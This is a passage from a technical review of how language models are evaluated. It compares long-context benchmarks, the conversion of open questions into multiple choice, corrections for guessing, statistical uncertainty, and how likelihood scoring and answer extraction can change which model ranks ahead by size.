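| Smaller → larger model | Correct when answering directly (%) | Correct after written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Plus | 30.2 → 44.3 | 30.8 → 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen2.5-72B | 27.0 → 39.4 | 29.8 → 38.8 |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o (August 2024) | 29.3 → 50.1 | 32.4 → 51.2 |
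| Llama-3.1-8B → Llama-3.1-70B | 30.0 → 31.6 | 30.4 → 36.2 |

For the Llama models, multiple choice restored the expected order only narrowly. When the models answered directly, the 70B model got eight more of the 503 questions right than the 8B model. That lead of 1.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about three points. Llama-3.3-70B, a newer model the same size as the first 70B, got one fewer question right than the 8B model. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the older 70B model's lead over the 8B grew to 5.8 points, about two standard errors. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's size may make its results unstable.

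Which model led also depended on the length of the text. With direct answers, the 70B model led by 41.1% to 35.0% on texts under 32,000 words. On longer texts, the 8B model led by only three questions out of 323. The 70B model may have struggled with very long inputs, but both models scored so close to the 25% expected from guessing that the comparison is weak evidence of this. The longest texts also exceeded the models' input limit, so the researchers cut out the middle, which may have removed the relevant passage.

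A larger model can still score below smaller ones from other families when answers are graded by exact option matching. Mistral-Large-2407, with 123 billion parameters, got 26.6% right when answering directly, less than Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. With written reasoning, it got 33.6% and scored above both. The scoring rule was the same in both runs, so the order changed because of how the models produced their answers.

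The team's question selection may have added to the size trend. GPT-4o mini was one of the three models that screened the questions for difficulty, and the other two, GLM-4-Air and GLM-4-Flash, were chosen partly for speed. Removing questions that all three could answer tends to lower the scores of these models and similar ones. GPT-4o mini's low score is therefore partly due to the screening, although a question stayed in if even one of the three got it wrong.

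A correct choice also doesn't prove that a model read the document. When Bai and colleagues asked the questions without the texts, Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 30.0% to 25.8%, about the level of guessing, and GPT-4o dropped from 50.1% to 33.1%. GPT-4o therefore did better without the documents than Llama-3.1-8B did with them. The researchers suggest that models had seen some of the novels and code during training. Whatever the cause, 33.1% is a better baseline for GPT-4o than the 25% expected from guessing. The no-document baseline differs from model to model, as the random-pairing floor did in the Reddit study.

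### Both kinds of benchmark in 2026

Developers still use these benchmarks to test newer models. *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026), which proposes a method for handling long inputs, reports accuracy on LongBench v2 under the official rules. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a new language model, gives LongBench v2 results for all 503 questions and for a filtered set of 416. The filter removes 40% of the questions about code repositories and none of those about long conversations, so the two overall scores weight the tasks differently. The report also lists results for each category, so readers can see whether one kind of task determines a model's rank, as the lookup task did on ∞Bench.

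RULER also remains in use, sometimes at lengths too short to show the 2024 reversal. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) runs it at about 4,000, 16,000 and 33,000 tokens, but Llama-3.1-70B still scored close to 95 at 32K and dropped sharply only between 64K and 128K. The paper also cuts the input short for models that cannot take the full length. As the paper notes, such a model can still find the hidden item if it is in the part that was kept, and a string check will then count the answer as correct.

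## Converting open questions into multiple choice

LongBench v2 uses multiple-choice questions that people wrote from scratch. Converting an existing open-ended benchmark takes less work because it keeps the questions and answers and adds only the wrong options.

No known study finds that a smaller model beats a larger one on BERTScore and then gives both models the same questions as multiple choice. The evidence that BERTScore can misrank models and the evidence that multiple choice corrects this therefore come from different studies, with different questions and mostly different models. *TS-Skill* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came close. It scored questions about time series, such as heart rates and server traffic, both with BERTScore and as multiple choice, but used BERTScore only as a sanity check and based no main claims on it.

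The most complete case, though still partial, involves word overlap. In *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models that answer questions about images. On VQAv2, a benchmark with short reference answers, GPT-4o scored 32% under the official word-matching program and 88% after people corrected the program's mistakes. The team then built an LLM judge whose grades agreed closely with the human ones (0.95) and used it to rank all 12 models. The program's ranking was almost unrelated to the judge's, with a rank correlation of 0.09.

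The same paper also shows that a good judge may be enough if one only needs a ranking. On a second benchmark, where answers average 63 words, two versions of GPT-4o ranked the 12 models identically, although the later version gave scores about 6% higher. Zhang, Su and colleagues object mainly that judges are costly and that scores from different years can't be compared once a developer retires the old version. Multiple choice avoids both problems. In their main results, they do not test whether the converted questions rank the models in the same order as the judge did.

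### The steps of a conversion

The team's system, AutoConverter, uses copies of GPT-4o in different roles to write and check the options. One of its questions shows a circle with diameter AB and a point C on the edge, gives AC as 8 inches and BC as 15, and asks for the radius. The answer is 8.5, half of the 17-inch diameter. A full conversion goes as follows:

1. Keep the question and the reference answer, which becomes the correct option.
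2. Generate distractors. In AutoConverter, each of several copies of GPT-4o proposes wrong answers of one kind, such as a misunderstood concept, a misread image or a slip in reasoning. Another copy criticises the proposals, and the first ones revise them. For the circle they produced 17 (the diameter instead of the radius), 23 (the two sides added together) and 9.5 (17 halved wrongly).
3. Select the hardest three.
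4. Check that every distractor is wrong. A further copy of GPT-4o scores the question from 1 to 5, where 5 means strong confidence that only one option is correct.
5. Refine. If the score is below 4, GPT-4o rewrites the distractors and the checker scores them again, for up to three rounds.
6. Shuffle the options, so that a model with a preference for one letter gains nothing from it.
7. Score. The model picks a letter, and exact option matching gives 1 or 0.

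Steps 3 and 4 conflict because the hardest distractor to reject is one that is also correct. The team showed this by removing parts of the system and testing four models on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. The models averaged 40.7% with the complete system and 37.8% without the rewriting in step 5. Removing the rewriting made the questions harder, but it also lowered the checker's average score from 4.69 to 4.28, so some of the added difficulty probably came from faulty questions.

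The choice of distractors also affects how far apart two models appear. LLaVA-1.5-7B led PaliGemma-3B by 1.8 points with MMMU's original, human-written distractors, by 6.4 with distractors from a one-sentence prompt, and by 9.4 with AutoConverter's. The four models ranked in the same order with all three sets. Differences in the gaps between models across benchmarks may therefore partly reflect how the distractors were written.

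### Questions with more than one right answer

Zhang, Su and colleagues applied AutoConverter to 9,450 questions from 20 datasets. Twelve of the datasets were open-ended. The other eight were already multiple choice and received new distractors. Six PhD students then reviewed every question the checker had scored below 5 and a sample of 1,101 of the rest.

| Checker's score | Questions | Share that reviewers judged correct |
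|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 51% |
| 2 | 162 | 51% |
| 3 | 399 | 63% |
| 4 | 635 | 84% |
| 5 | 8,151 | 95% |

The checker is useful for deciding which questions people should review, but it can't replace human review. Half of the questions with the lowest score were fine, and 5% of those with the highest score, 5, were faulty. The team removed the faulty questions that reviewers found, which left 9,018. About 7,050 of those had a score of 5 and no human review. If 5% of them are faulty, the finished benchmark contains around 350 faulty questions, or 4%.

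The reviewers traced 59% of the faults to wrong answers in the original datasets, and the team estimates that AutoConverter itself introduced faults into only 2% of the questions that scored 5. In one respect, a wrong reference answer does more harm in multiple choice than in open questions, because the options may not include the right answer for a model to choose.

*TS-Skill* checks for more mechanical faults. When the correct answer is a number, a time or a label, a template alters it to make the distractors, but the altered version can still be correct. For example, "90" is not a wrong option when the answer is "90 minutes", and a correct date is still correct in another format. An option such as "rising, then flat" contains the correct answer "rising" and may be defensible. Wang and colleagues had a language model audit every question made by template for such cases, and they regenerated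 the options wherever it found one. This kind of audit takes little work and suits questions with short factual answers, but it would not detect that two differently worded explanations are both true.

Faulty questions usually do more to hide differences between models than to favor one model over another. If two options are correct but the answer key accepts only one, any model that knows the subject may lose the point. Good models therefore lose more points than weak ones, which narrows the gap between them. With 4% of questions faulty, the effect is small unless the models have similar scores.

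### What exact option matching removes

Exact option matching scores every correct choice 1 and every wrong choice 0, so the style term *t* drops out of the earlier formula and a model's mean score equals its accuracy, *p*.

In the drug example, "The drug raises blood pressure" scores 0 as an option, instead of 0.98. Wang and colleagues found that even single words with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings. In one widely used encoder, "increasing" and "decreasing" had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so Wang and colleagues matched such labels with a fixed table of synonyms instead of embeddings, even for free-text answers.

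The *p* that remains is a different quantity, however. It is the share of questions on which the model picks the correct option, and a model may recognise an answer that it could not have written. The options can also contain an option shortcut, a cue that lets the model pick correctly without answering the question, and the program that reads the model's choice can misread it. (The next two sections take these up.)

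Exact matching also gives no partial credit. Wang and colleagues point out that if the true count is 5, answers of 4.8 and 100 are equally wrong in multiple choice, although 4.8 is nearly right. Their free-text scoring gives half marks for a count that is off by one. The lack of partial credit hardly matters for a benchmark of names and dates, but it can hide a real difference between two models on estimates and measurements.

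### Correcting for guesses

Multiple-choice accuracy includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows a share *s* of the answers and picks at random among *k* options on the rest. Its accuracy is

*a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*,

and solving for *s* gives the usual correction for guessing:

*s* = (*a* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*).

With four options, 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%, and 62% becomes 49.3%. The gap between the two models grows from 8 points to 10.7. Like the rescaling of BERTScore, this doesn't change their order. The correction is useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options, or for comparing multiple choice with free text. An accuracy of 62% on two options corresponds to knowing only 24% of the answers. *RECOM* similarly recommends publishing the BERTScore of randomly paired answers next to the real one.

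The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or has no idea, so it gives too high a score to a model with partial knowledge. If a model knows 60% of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on the others, it will get half of those right on average, for a total of 80%. The correction lowers this to 73%, which is still above the 60% the model knows.

If weaker models get more of their correct answers by luck, their results should also change more when the scoring rule changes. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compared standard scoring with several alternatives and found that weaker models tended to be less consistent across them on two benchmarks, ARC and SuperGPQA, though guessing is only one possible reason.

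### How sure a ranking is

Removing the style term doesn't remove random error from the choice of questions. Take the same two models, with 70% and 62%, on a test of 500 questions. If they had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.62 × 0.38/500) ≈ 0.030,

or 3.0 percentage points. The 8-point lead is 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the 95% interval for the true lead runs from about 2 to 14 points. A lead of 2 points would need a test of roughly 4,500 questions to reach even two standard errors.

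Models normally answer the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise than this. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help show which is better. A net lead of 40 questions could come from 70 that only the first model got right and 30 that only the second did. The standard error is then √(100 − 40²/500)/500, or 2.0 points, and the interval narrows to between 4 and 12 points. Calculating this requires results on individual questions, which many papers leave out.

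Correcting for guesses doesn't make a comparison more certain, since it enlarges the gap between models and the standard error by the same factor. Guessing makes each question less informative. For a model that knows 60% of the answers, 500 open-ended questions with a flawless grader give a standard error of 2.2 points. The four-option version gives 2.7 after correction, and matching the open-ended precision would take about 56% more questions. Conversion is still worthwhile if the alternative is a grader with a systematic error, because adding questions doesn't reduce that error.

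### Trick questions in two formats

The remaining question is whether conversion changes which model ranks first. In *RuozhiBench*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) posed 677 trick questions in both free-text and multiple-choice form. The questions came from a Chinese internet forum and were translated into English. One asks why a laptop's fan is still loud after the user pressed the mute button. Three LLM judges rated each free-text answer from 0 to 4, using a note that explained the trick.

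The judges applied very different standards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were on average about two points lower than Llama-3.3-70B's, on a scale that spans only four points. This was one of the team's reasons for making a multiple-choice version. Each question has two options, both written earlier by the tested models and usually more than two points apart in average rating. The higher-rated option counts as correct. The team showed every model each pair in both orders.

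The seven models with the best free-text scores did as follows, with their ranks among 16 models in brackets:

| Model | Free text, LLM judges | Multiple choice, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-haiku | 62.00 (1) | 40.77 (9) |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 58.99 (2) | 46.48 (5) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 57.78 (3) | 56.90 (1) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.73 (4) | 49.37 (4) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.74 (5) | 49.82 (3) |
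| GPT-4o | 54.43 (6) | 53.12 (2) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.35 (7) | 45.99 (6) |

Claude-3-haiku fell from first place to the middle of the table. Before the correction, it chose the better answer 70.4% of the time, compared with 78.4% for Llama-3.1-70B. This 8-point gap on 677 questions is more than three standard errors, so noise alone does not explain the fall.

Even so, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.909 over all the models. Much of that comes from three small models that scored close to zero in multiple choice, one of them because it always picked the first option. Without these three, the correlation drops to 0.75, and among the seven models in the table it is −0.43, mostly because of Claude-3-haiku. As with BERTScore on the translation systems, a high overall correlation is weak evidence about how the best models rank.

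Zhai and colleagues report that larger models did better in both formats, but there are exceptions. Qwen2.5-32B beat Qwen2.5-72B by 3 points in free text, while the larger model led by less than half a point in multiple choice, which is no real difference. Claude-3-haiku beat Claude-3-sonnet, which Anthropic sells as the larger model, by 22 points in free text and by 6 in multiple choice, though the 6-point gap is small enough to be chance.

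It isn't clear which ranking is better. The multiple-choice answer key comes from the same judges whose disagreement prompted the conversion, although large gaps in their average ratings make it more reliable than any single rating. The two formats also test different skills, since a model answering in free text has to notice the trick without help, while one of the two multiple-choice options will often mention it. Claude-3-haiku may be good at noticing tricks but only average at choosing between two answers. Because LLM judges graded the free-text answers, this experiment can't show how conversion would change a BERTScore ranking.

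### Starting from multiple choice

Other teams instead turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. *AnesSuite* (2025) did this for 64 anaesthesiology exam questions that a reader can answer without seeing the options. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed phrases like "which of the following" and changed as little else as possible. Two LLM judges then scored ten models' answers from 0 to 10.

The paper reports a strong correlation between the judges' scores and multiple-choice accuracy and concludes that multiple choice is a reliable substitute. Its published figures show weaker correlations, 0.53 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 0.70 with Gemini. Claude 3.7 causes most of the disagreement. It came last with both judges, at 5.11 and 5.35, but tied with GPT-4o for third place on multiple choice, at 77%. Without Claude, the correlation with GPT-4.1's scores rises to 0.87.

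That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the accuracies come from the full English benchmark of 4,418 questions, not the 64 converted ones. All 64 also came from the category that demands the most reasoning, so Claude may have done worse on those.

*AnesSuite* also scored the open-ended answers by word overlap. Three models got an F1 of exactly 0.000, although the judges gave them around 6 out of 10. English answers to English questions nearly always share at least a few words with the reference, so a fault in processing the answers seems more likely than 64 complete failures. These scores can't be used to compare word overlap with multiple choice, but they show how a metric can rank models last for reasons unrelated to medicine.

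### Agreement overall, disagreement at the top

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVCBench*, ran a much larger comparison, with 6,077 questions about figures from cell-biology papers. Each question has an open-ended and a multiple-choice version, with the same figure. An LLM judge scored the open-ended answers from 1 to 5. On 884 answers, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.877 with the average of three human raters, so this judge is better validated than those in the other studies.

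The distractors come from mistakes that models made. The team collected twelve answers per question from each of a pool of models, kept those that the judge scored 2 or lower, and had a language model rewrite them in the style of the reference answer. Each distractor had to be between 0.95 and 1.25 times as long as the correct option, so that length would not give the answer away. Three biologists then reviewed all 7,923 questions, and the benchmark includes only the 6,077 that all three approved.

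Across eleven models, multiple-choice accuracy and the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.938. Among the seven open-weight models it was 0.955, but among the four proprietary ones, which were also the four best, it was only 0.208. A correlation based on four models is very imprecise, so the scores themselves are more informative. The last two columns cover the questions that ask for a hypothesis and a way to test it:

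| Model | All questions: judge | All questions: multiple choice | Hypotheses: judge | Hypotheses: multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 3.28 | 55.1% | 2.76 | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 3.16 | 43.7% | 2.72 | 33.9% |
| Grok-4.6 | 3.10 | 50.3% | 2.56 | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.68 | 49.4% | 2.62 | 52.5% |

GPT-5.6-luna came second of the four models in free text and last in multiple choice. It scored 5.6 points below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gap too large to be chance with this many questions. Most of the disagreement between the formats comes from the hypothesis questions, where four of the six pairs of models swap order.

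The judge may be part of the reason, because its scores agreed less well with people's on hypotheses (0.709) than on questions about what a figure shows (0.909). Li and colleagues also found that scores for hypotheses depend heavily on the grading instructions. When two biologists graded answers to 24 questions using instructions that rewarded a testable proposal instead of a critique of the alternatives, they gave GPT-5.6-sol about 4.8 out of 5.

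The options could also be at fault. A model may form a reasonable hypothesis that differs from the paper's and matches none of the options. The team describes cases in which a model wrote a defensible hypothesis and then chose an option that contradicted it, and others in which a model chose the correct option but gave an explanation inconsistent with it. Converting an open-ended question of this kind to multiple choice changes what the question tests.

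### When the smaller model leads only in multiple choice

In *LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), converting open-ended questions to multiple choice would produce a size reversal rather than remove one. The benchmark has 1,080 questions about recordings that last from ten minutes to almost three hours, and each question has an open-ended and a multiple-choice version. LLM judges grade the open-ended answers against a list of points specific to each question.

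| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Open-ended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 74.6 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 68.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.3 | 54.6 |
| Voxtral-Mini (3 billion parameters) | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| Voxtral-Small (24 billion parameters) | 38.1 | 24.6 |

The 3-billion-parameter Voxtral model scored higher than the 24-billion-parameter one in multiple choice, but lower in free text. Its multiple-choice lead of 1.3 points is smaller than the standard error of about 2 points, which suggests that this format could not separate the two models. Both models could process only the first 40 minutes of a recording, but the pattern was the same on recordings short enough to process in full.

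Gemini 3 Flash came first in free text and fourth in multiple choice. Huang and colleagues compared the formats question by question for the closed models and found that a correct choice only weakly predicted a good written answer. The difference was largest for questions about when something happens, where accuracy fell to about half without the options. Given four possible times, a model can confirm one that it could not have produced. Counting questions were hard in both formats.

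Some of the multiple-choice accuracy did not depend on listening. GPT-5.4 got 40.9% right when given only the questions and options, far above the 25% expected from guessing, even though the developers had used a language model to filter out guessable questions. If 40.9% is the score achievable without listening, correcting for it lowers Gemini 3.1 Pro's 72.3% to 53%, rather than the 63% obtained by correcting for 25%. Similarly, on a sample of 300 six-option questions from *OmniVCBench*, GPT-5.6-sol got 34.7% right without seeing the figure, twice the rate of chance, and 57.3% with it.

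### The size trend in both formats

Within a model family, the larger model usually leads on converted questions. Zhang, Su and colleagues tested 33 models on their benchmark:

| Family (billions of parameters) | Correct, from smallest to largest (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (2, 7, 72) | 71.5, 78.1, 85.0 |
| VILA1.5 (3, 8, 13, 40) | 57.5, 60.7, 63.4, 74.7 |
| Cambrian (8, 13, 34) | 69.6, 70.0, 77.0 |
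| DeepSeek-VL (1.3, 7) | 56.1, 63.2 |
| LLaVA1.5 (7, 13) | 51.8, 53.9 |
| Chameleon (7, 30) | 36.4, 44.2 |
| InstructBLIP (7, 13) | 42.1, 41.1 |

InstructBLIP is the only exception, and its gap of one point on about 8,000 questions is not much more than a standard error. Between families, though, smaller models often beat larger ones by wide margins. Qwen2-VL-2B beat Chameleon-30B by 27 points. This is probably because some developers trained better models than others. Style can't explain it, since the answers are single letters.

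Free-text questions can show the size trend as clearly as multiple choice if the grader measures correctness. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on medical questions. The larger model led by an average of 8.7 points with answer options and 13.4 points without them. When the study replaced two closed models of unknown size with open ones, the leads were 7.2 and 10.9 points. Guessing explains part of the difference between the formats, because a 13.4-point lead in knowledge would shrink to 10 points on four-option questions.

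Several of the models that rose in the free-text ranking were small or fast proprietary models, such as Claude-3-haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found the same tendency and suggested that developers tune these models for conversation. If so, multiple choice leaves out a skill that matters to users.

In *TS-Skill*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led in multiple choice with 78.0%, and GPT-4o led in free text. OpenAI's o3-mini came last of ten models in multiple choice, with 33.5%, but second to GPT-4o in free text, with 60.8% under the paper's structured scoring. Its multiple-choice rank was low because of the format of its replies. It often wrote out its reasoning when the instructions asked for a single letter, and the scoring program gave 0 to every reply in which it could not find one.

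## How the chosen option is read can create or remove a size trend

Exact option matching works only if the evaluator can tell which option the model chose, as o3-mini's unreadable replies in *TS-Skill* showed. Evaluators identify the chosen option in four main ways, which can rank the same models differently.

Take the football question again, with the options A) Van Dijk, B) Weghorst, C) Gakpo and D) Depay.

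- **Extract a letter from a written reply.** Suppose the model writes, "It can't be A, who is a defender, so I'd say Weghorst." A person sees that it chose B. A program that takes the first letter gets A, and one that looks for "Answer:" followed by a letter finds nothing.
- **Compare the probabilities of the letters.** A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The evaluator ends the prompt with "Answer:" and takes whichever of the four letters is most probable.
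- **Compare the probabilities of the option texts.** The evaluator calculates how probable "Wout Weghorst" is as a continuation of the question, does the same for the other names, and takes the highest.
- **Match a written answer to the nearest option.** The model writes out its answer, and a second model decides which option is closest.

Researchers call any comparison of probabilities "likelihood scoring". It takes little compute, and the model cannot fail by replying in the wrong format. But the probability of a text depends on its wording as well as on the facts the model has learned.

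### First by written answers, last by likelihood

Abootorabi, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026), in *Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench*, asked models 7,747 four-option questions about images, in English and in Arabic. They extracted letters from written replies, counting a reply as wrong if it had no readable letter. For the open models, they also compared the probabilities of the option texts. Long texts are less probable than short ones simply because they contain more tokens, so the researchers averaged over an option's *k* tokens:

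score = (log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log P_*k*)/*k*,

where each P is the probability of one token given the image, the question and the option's earlier tokens. The option with the highest score counts as the model's choice.

| Model | English, written (%) | English, likelihood (%) | Arabic, written (%) | Arabic, likelihood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 79.6 | 60.9 | 72.9 | 40.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.7 | 45.0 | 83.6 | 39.8 |
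| Gemma 3 27B | 88.3 | 33.6 | 85.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 | 65.4 | 79.2 | 50.3 |

In English, Gemma 3's accuracy rises with size when the models write their answers but falls steeply with size under likelihood scoring. The standard errors are about half a point, too small for chance to explain either trend.

Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that larger scale and heavier instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) improve a model's written answers but make its underlying probabilities less reliable. They also suggest that Gemma 3 relies more on surface patterns than Qwen does. They doubt that the scoring method is the cause, because it affected the models so unequally.

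A faulty scoring method can lower some models' scores much more than others'. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The model scored 77.2% when graded on its written answers, but 21.1%, worse than guessing, when graded on the probabilities of the answer letters at the start of a chat reply. If a chat reply normally starts with a word such as "The", the letters' probabilities at that point reveal little about the model's answer. Likelihood scoring with a plain prompt gave 75.8%, so the model could identify most of the correct answers. The gap between the written-answer score and the chat-reply letter score was 56 points for this model, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B.

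Two details of the Gemma results also suggest a fault in the scoring. In Arabic, the 27B model ranks first under likelihood scoring, which would be odd if size itself damaged the probabilities. On English questions about recognising things such as flags, colours and traffic signs, likelihood scores fell from 49% for the smallest model to 23% for the next and 14% for the 27B model. Random guessing would get about 25%, so something was steering the 27B model towards wrong options. Its written answers to the same questions were 86% correct.

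Averaging over tokens could have this effect. Suppose an image shows a stop sign, and a model gives the one-token option "Stop" a probability of 0.2. It gives the first token of the wrong option, "Give way to oncoming traffic", a probability of 0.01, but gives each of the other four tokens 0.9 because the phrase is easy to complete once begun. The wrong option is about 30 times less probable as a whole, yet its average log probability is −1.01, against −1.61 for "Stop", so averaging selects it. This invented example is only a possible explanation for Gemma's results.

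Whatever the cause, a model that picks the right option in 88% of its written answers still has the information needed to pick it. If the written answers are the standard of correctness, likelihood scoring reversed the ranking here, even though both methods match options exactly.

### Familiar wording raises an option's probability

In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained their own models to separate the effect of wording from that of knowledge. They trained one group on a collection of English web texts, another on a Spanish translation of it, and a third model on English text that had been translated into Spanish and back. The training texts therefore contained the same facts in different words.

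On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on the original English scored 72.3% under likelihood scoring, and the one trained on back-translated English scored 70.0%. How log probabilities are combined also affects the gap between models. In a separate comparison on ARC-Easy, the English model led the Spanish one by 5.3 points with total log probabilities and by 8.0 points with per-token averages, the method used for BloomBench. When the two models wrote their own answers, they tied at about 33%.

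The researchers then replaced only the correct option with the paraphrase the model rated most probable. They summarise the gain as 5 to 8 points, but their detailed results for ARC show about 8 points for the 1B model and 14 for the 3B and 8B models. They conclude that many apparent errors come from mismatched phrasing rather than missing knowledge.

Part of that gain comes from the test's design. Choosing the best of several wordings can only raise an option's probability, and the test did this only for the correct option. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy on ARC by 12 to 13 points.

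Their proposed method, ParaEval, gives every option up to six wordings and keeps the most probable wording of each. This compares the options more fairly and barely changes most scores. On ARC-Easy, the 1B English model went from 72.3% to 70.5%, averaged over three training runs, partly because some distractors had been awkwardly worded and so were easy to reject. The method helps mainly when comparing models. On ARC-Easy, the original English model's lead over the back-translated one shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a text, its 4.4-point lead became a 1.3-point deficit.

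ParaEval did not remove the size trend. On MMLU, the English models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 33.5%, 37.3% and 41.2% with the original wording, and 34.4%, 38.3% and 42.1% with ParaEval. Unfamiliar wording can create a false gap between models trained on different text, but it does not explain why the larger models in this family did better. Likelihood scoring also kept these models in order of size, although it reversed the order for Gemma 3 in English.

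### With and without the options in view

Likelihood scoring can also flatten a size trend. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) tested 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters on 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets. In the prompted version, each model received the question and options and answered with a letter. For the likelihood version, a language model turned every option into a statement, such as "The type of water formation formed by clouds is" followed by the option. The tested model processed each statement separately, and its choice was the option whose statement had the lowest perplexity, meaning the statement's tokens were the most predictable to the model on average.

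Prompted accuracy rose steeply with model size, while accuracy on the statements rose only slowly. Small models often did better on the statements, but large models did much better when prompted. Instruction tuning lowered the size at which prompting became more accurate, mainly by improving prompted answers. It had little effect on the statement scores, which counts against the idea that tuning generally ruins a model's probabilities.

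In a control on 51 of the models, the researchers again compared probabilities, but of the options themselves, after showing the model the question and the full list of options. Accuracy then rose with size about as steeply as it did for written answers, and the difference between the slopes was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.58). The weak size trend therefore appears when the model judges each statement alone, without a list to compare or a request to choose, and not whenever probabilities are used.

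Bondielli and colleagues infer that prompted accuracy combines knowledge with a learned skill at selecting answers, and that this skill improves with size and tuning. This is plausible, but the flatter curve doesn't measure knowledge alone. For most models, the best and second-best statements had almost the same perplexity, so slight differences in wording could decide the choice. A large model that has learned the answer may still assign slightly lower perplexity to a false statement. Subtracting one curve from the other would therefore not show how much of the size trend comes from skill at handling options.

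### Medical questions with the options removed

A more direct test removes the options and lets the model answer freely. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) did this with about 3,150 questions from three sets of medical exams. They dropped questions that make no sense without options, such as "all of the following except". A language model then matched each free-text answer to an option, and a second one checked whether answers that matched no option were valid alternatives.

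Without the options, all six small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) scored 5 to 12 points higher, while all five models that the researchers class as large scored 2.5 to 5 points lower. The average gap between the groups was 23 points in multiple choice and 12 in free text. If the free-text grades are right, about half of the multiple-choice gap came from how the models handled options.

Two Llama models show the pattern on different versions of the same questions:

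| Task | Llama-3-8B (%) | Llama-3.3-70B (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without options | 70.6 | 79.9 | 9.3 |
| Pick the correct option | 65.6 | 82.4 | 16.8 |
| Pick the three wrong options | 31.2 | 73.8 | 42.6 |

Picking the three wrong options takes the same medical knowledge as picking the right one, yet the gap is more than twice as large. The 70B model is also newer, so size isn't the only difference.

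Guessing should have raised the small models' multiple-choice scores. If Llama-3-8B knew 70.6% of the answers and guessed on the rest, it would score about 78% with four options, but it scored 65.6%. The distractors may have led it away from correct answers it would have given without seeing any options. Trouble answering by letter is a less likely cause, because all six small models scored even lower when they had to write out the chosen option instead.

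The free-text grading may have been generous, though. The matching model saw the options and was instructed to prefer the "most precise and medically correct" one when several were similar. It could therefore count a vague answer as correct, which would probably help weaker models more. In one example, it matched an answer recommending olopatadine eye drops to the option ketotifen, a different drug of the same type. People agreed with 95.5% of a sample of 300 matches, so matching errors could explain much of Llama-3-8B's 5-point advantage without options, but probably not Gemma-3-4B's 12-point improvement.

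These results also differ from those of *From Small to Large*, in which larger models had a bigger lead on medical questions without options. Multiple choice therefore does not always exaggerate the size trend, though the two studies used different models, questions and graders. But because multiple choice can underrate small models, a steep trend in that format is weak evidence about how well the same models would answer without options.

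Changing the labels on the answer options can change how models rank. GPT-5-mini ranked first of the five large models in standard multiple choice, with 90.6%. When the researchers replaced the letters with Roman numerals, it fell to fourth, with 80.8%, while Llama-3.3-70B rose slightly to 83.0%. The medical content of the questions stayed the same, so either GPT-5-mini handled the labels badly or the program misread its replies.

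### When the program misreads the reply

Verma measured misreading separately by saving one set of outputs and changing only the rule for extracting answers. The outputs were Qwen3-8B's solutions to 1,319 maths word problems from GSM8K, which ask for a number rather than an option. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.37% accuracy, and taking the number after a required marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule searched for phrases such as "answer is" or an equals sign. It gave 54.59% and often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

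A limit on reply length can distort scores in a similar way. In another of Verma's runs on the same problems, a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59% of the replies, and accuracy was 51.6%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, accuracy was 93.2%.

For multiple choice, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared extraction methods with human readers. They used eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and several kinds of prompt. The table gives each method's agreement with the human annotators, where 100 is perfect:

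| Method | No format required | Reasoning first | Fixed format required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | not usable | 94.1 |
| Program that searches for set phrases | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 |
| xFinder, an 8B model trained to extract answers | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Another human | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 |

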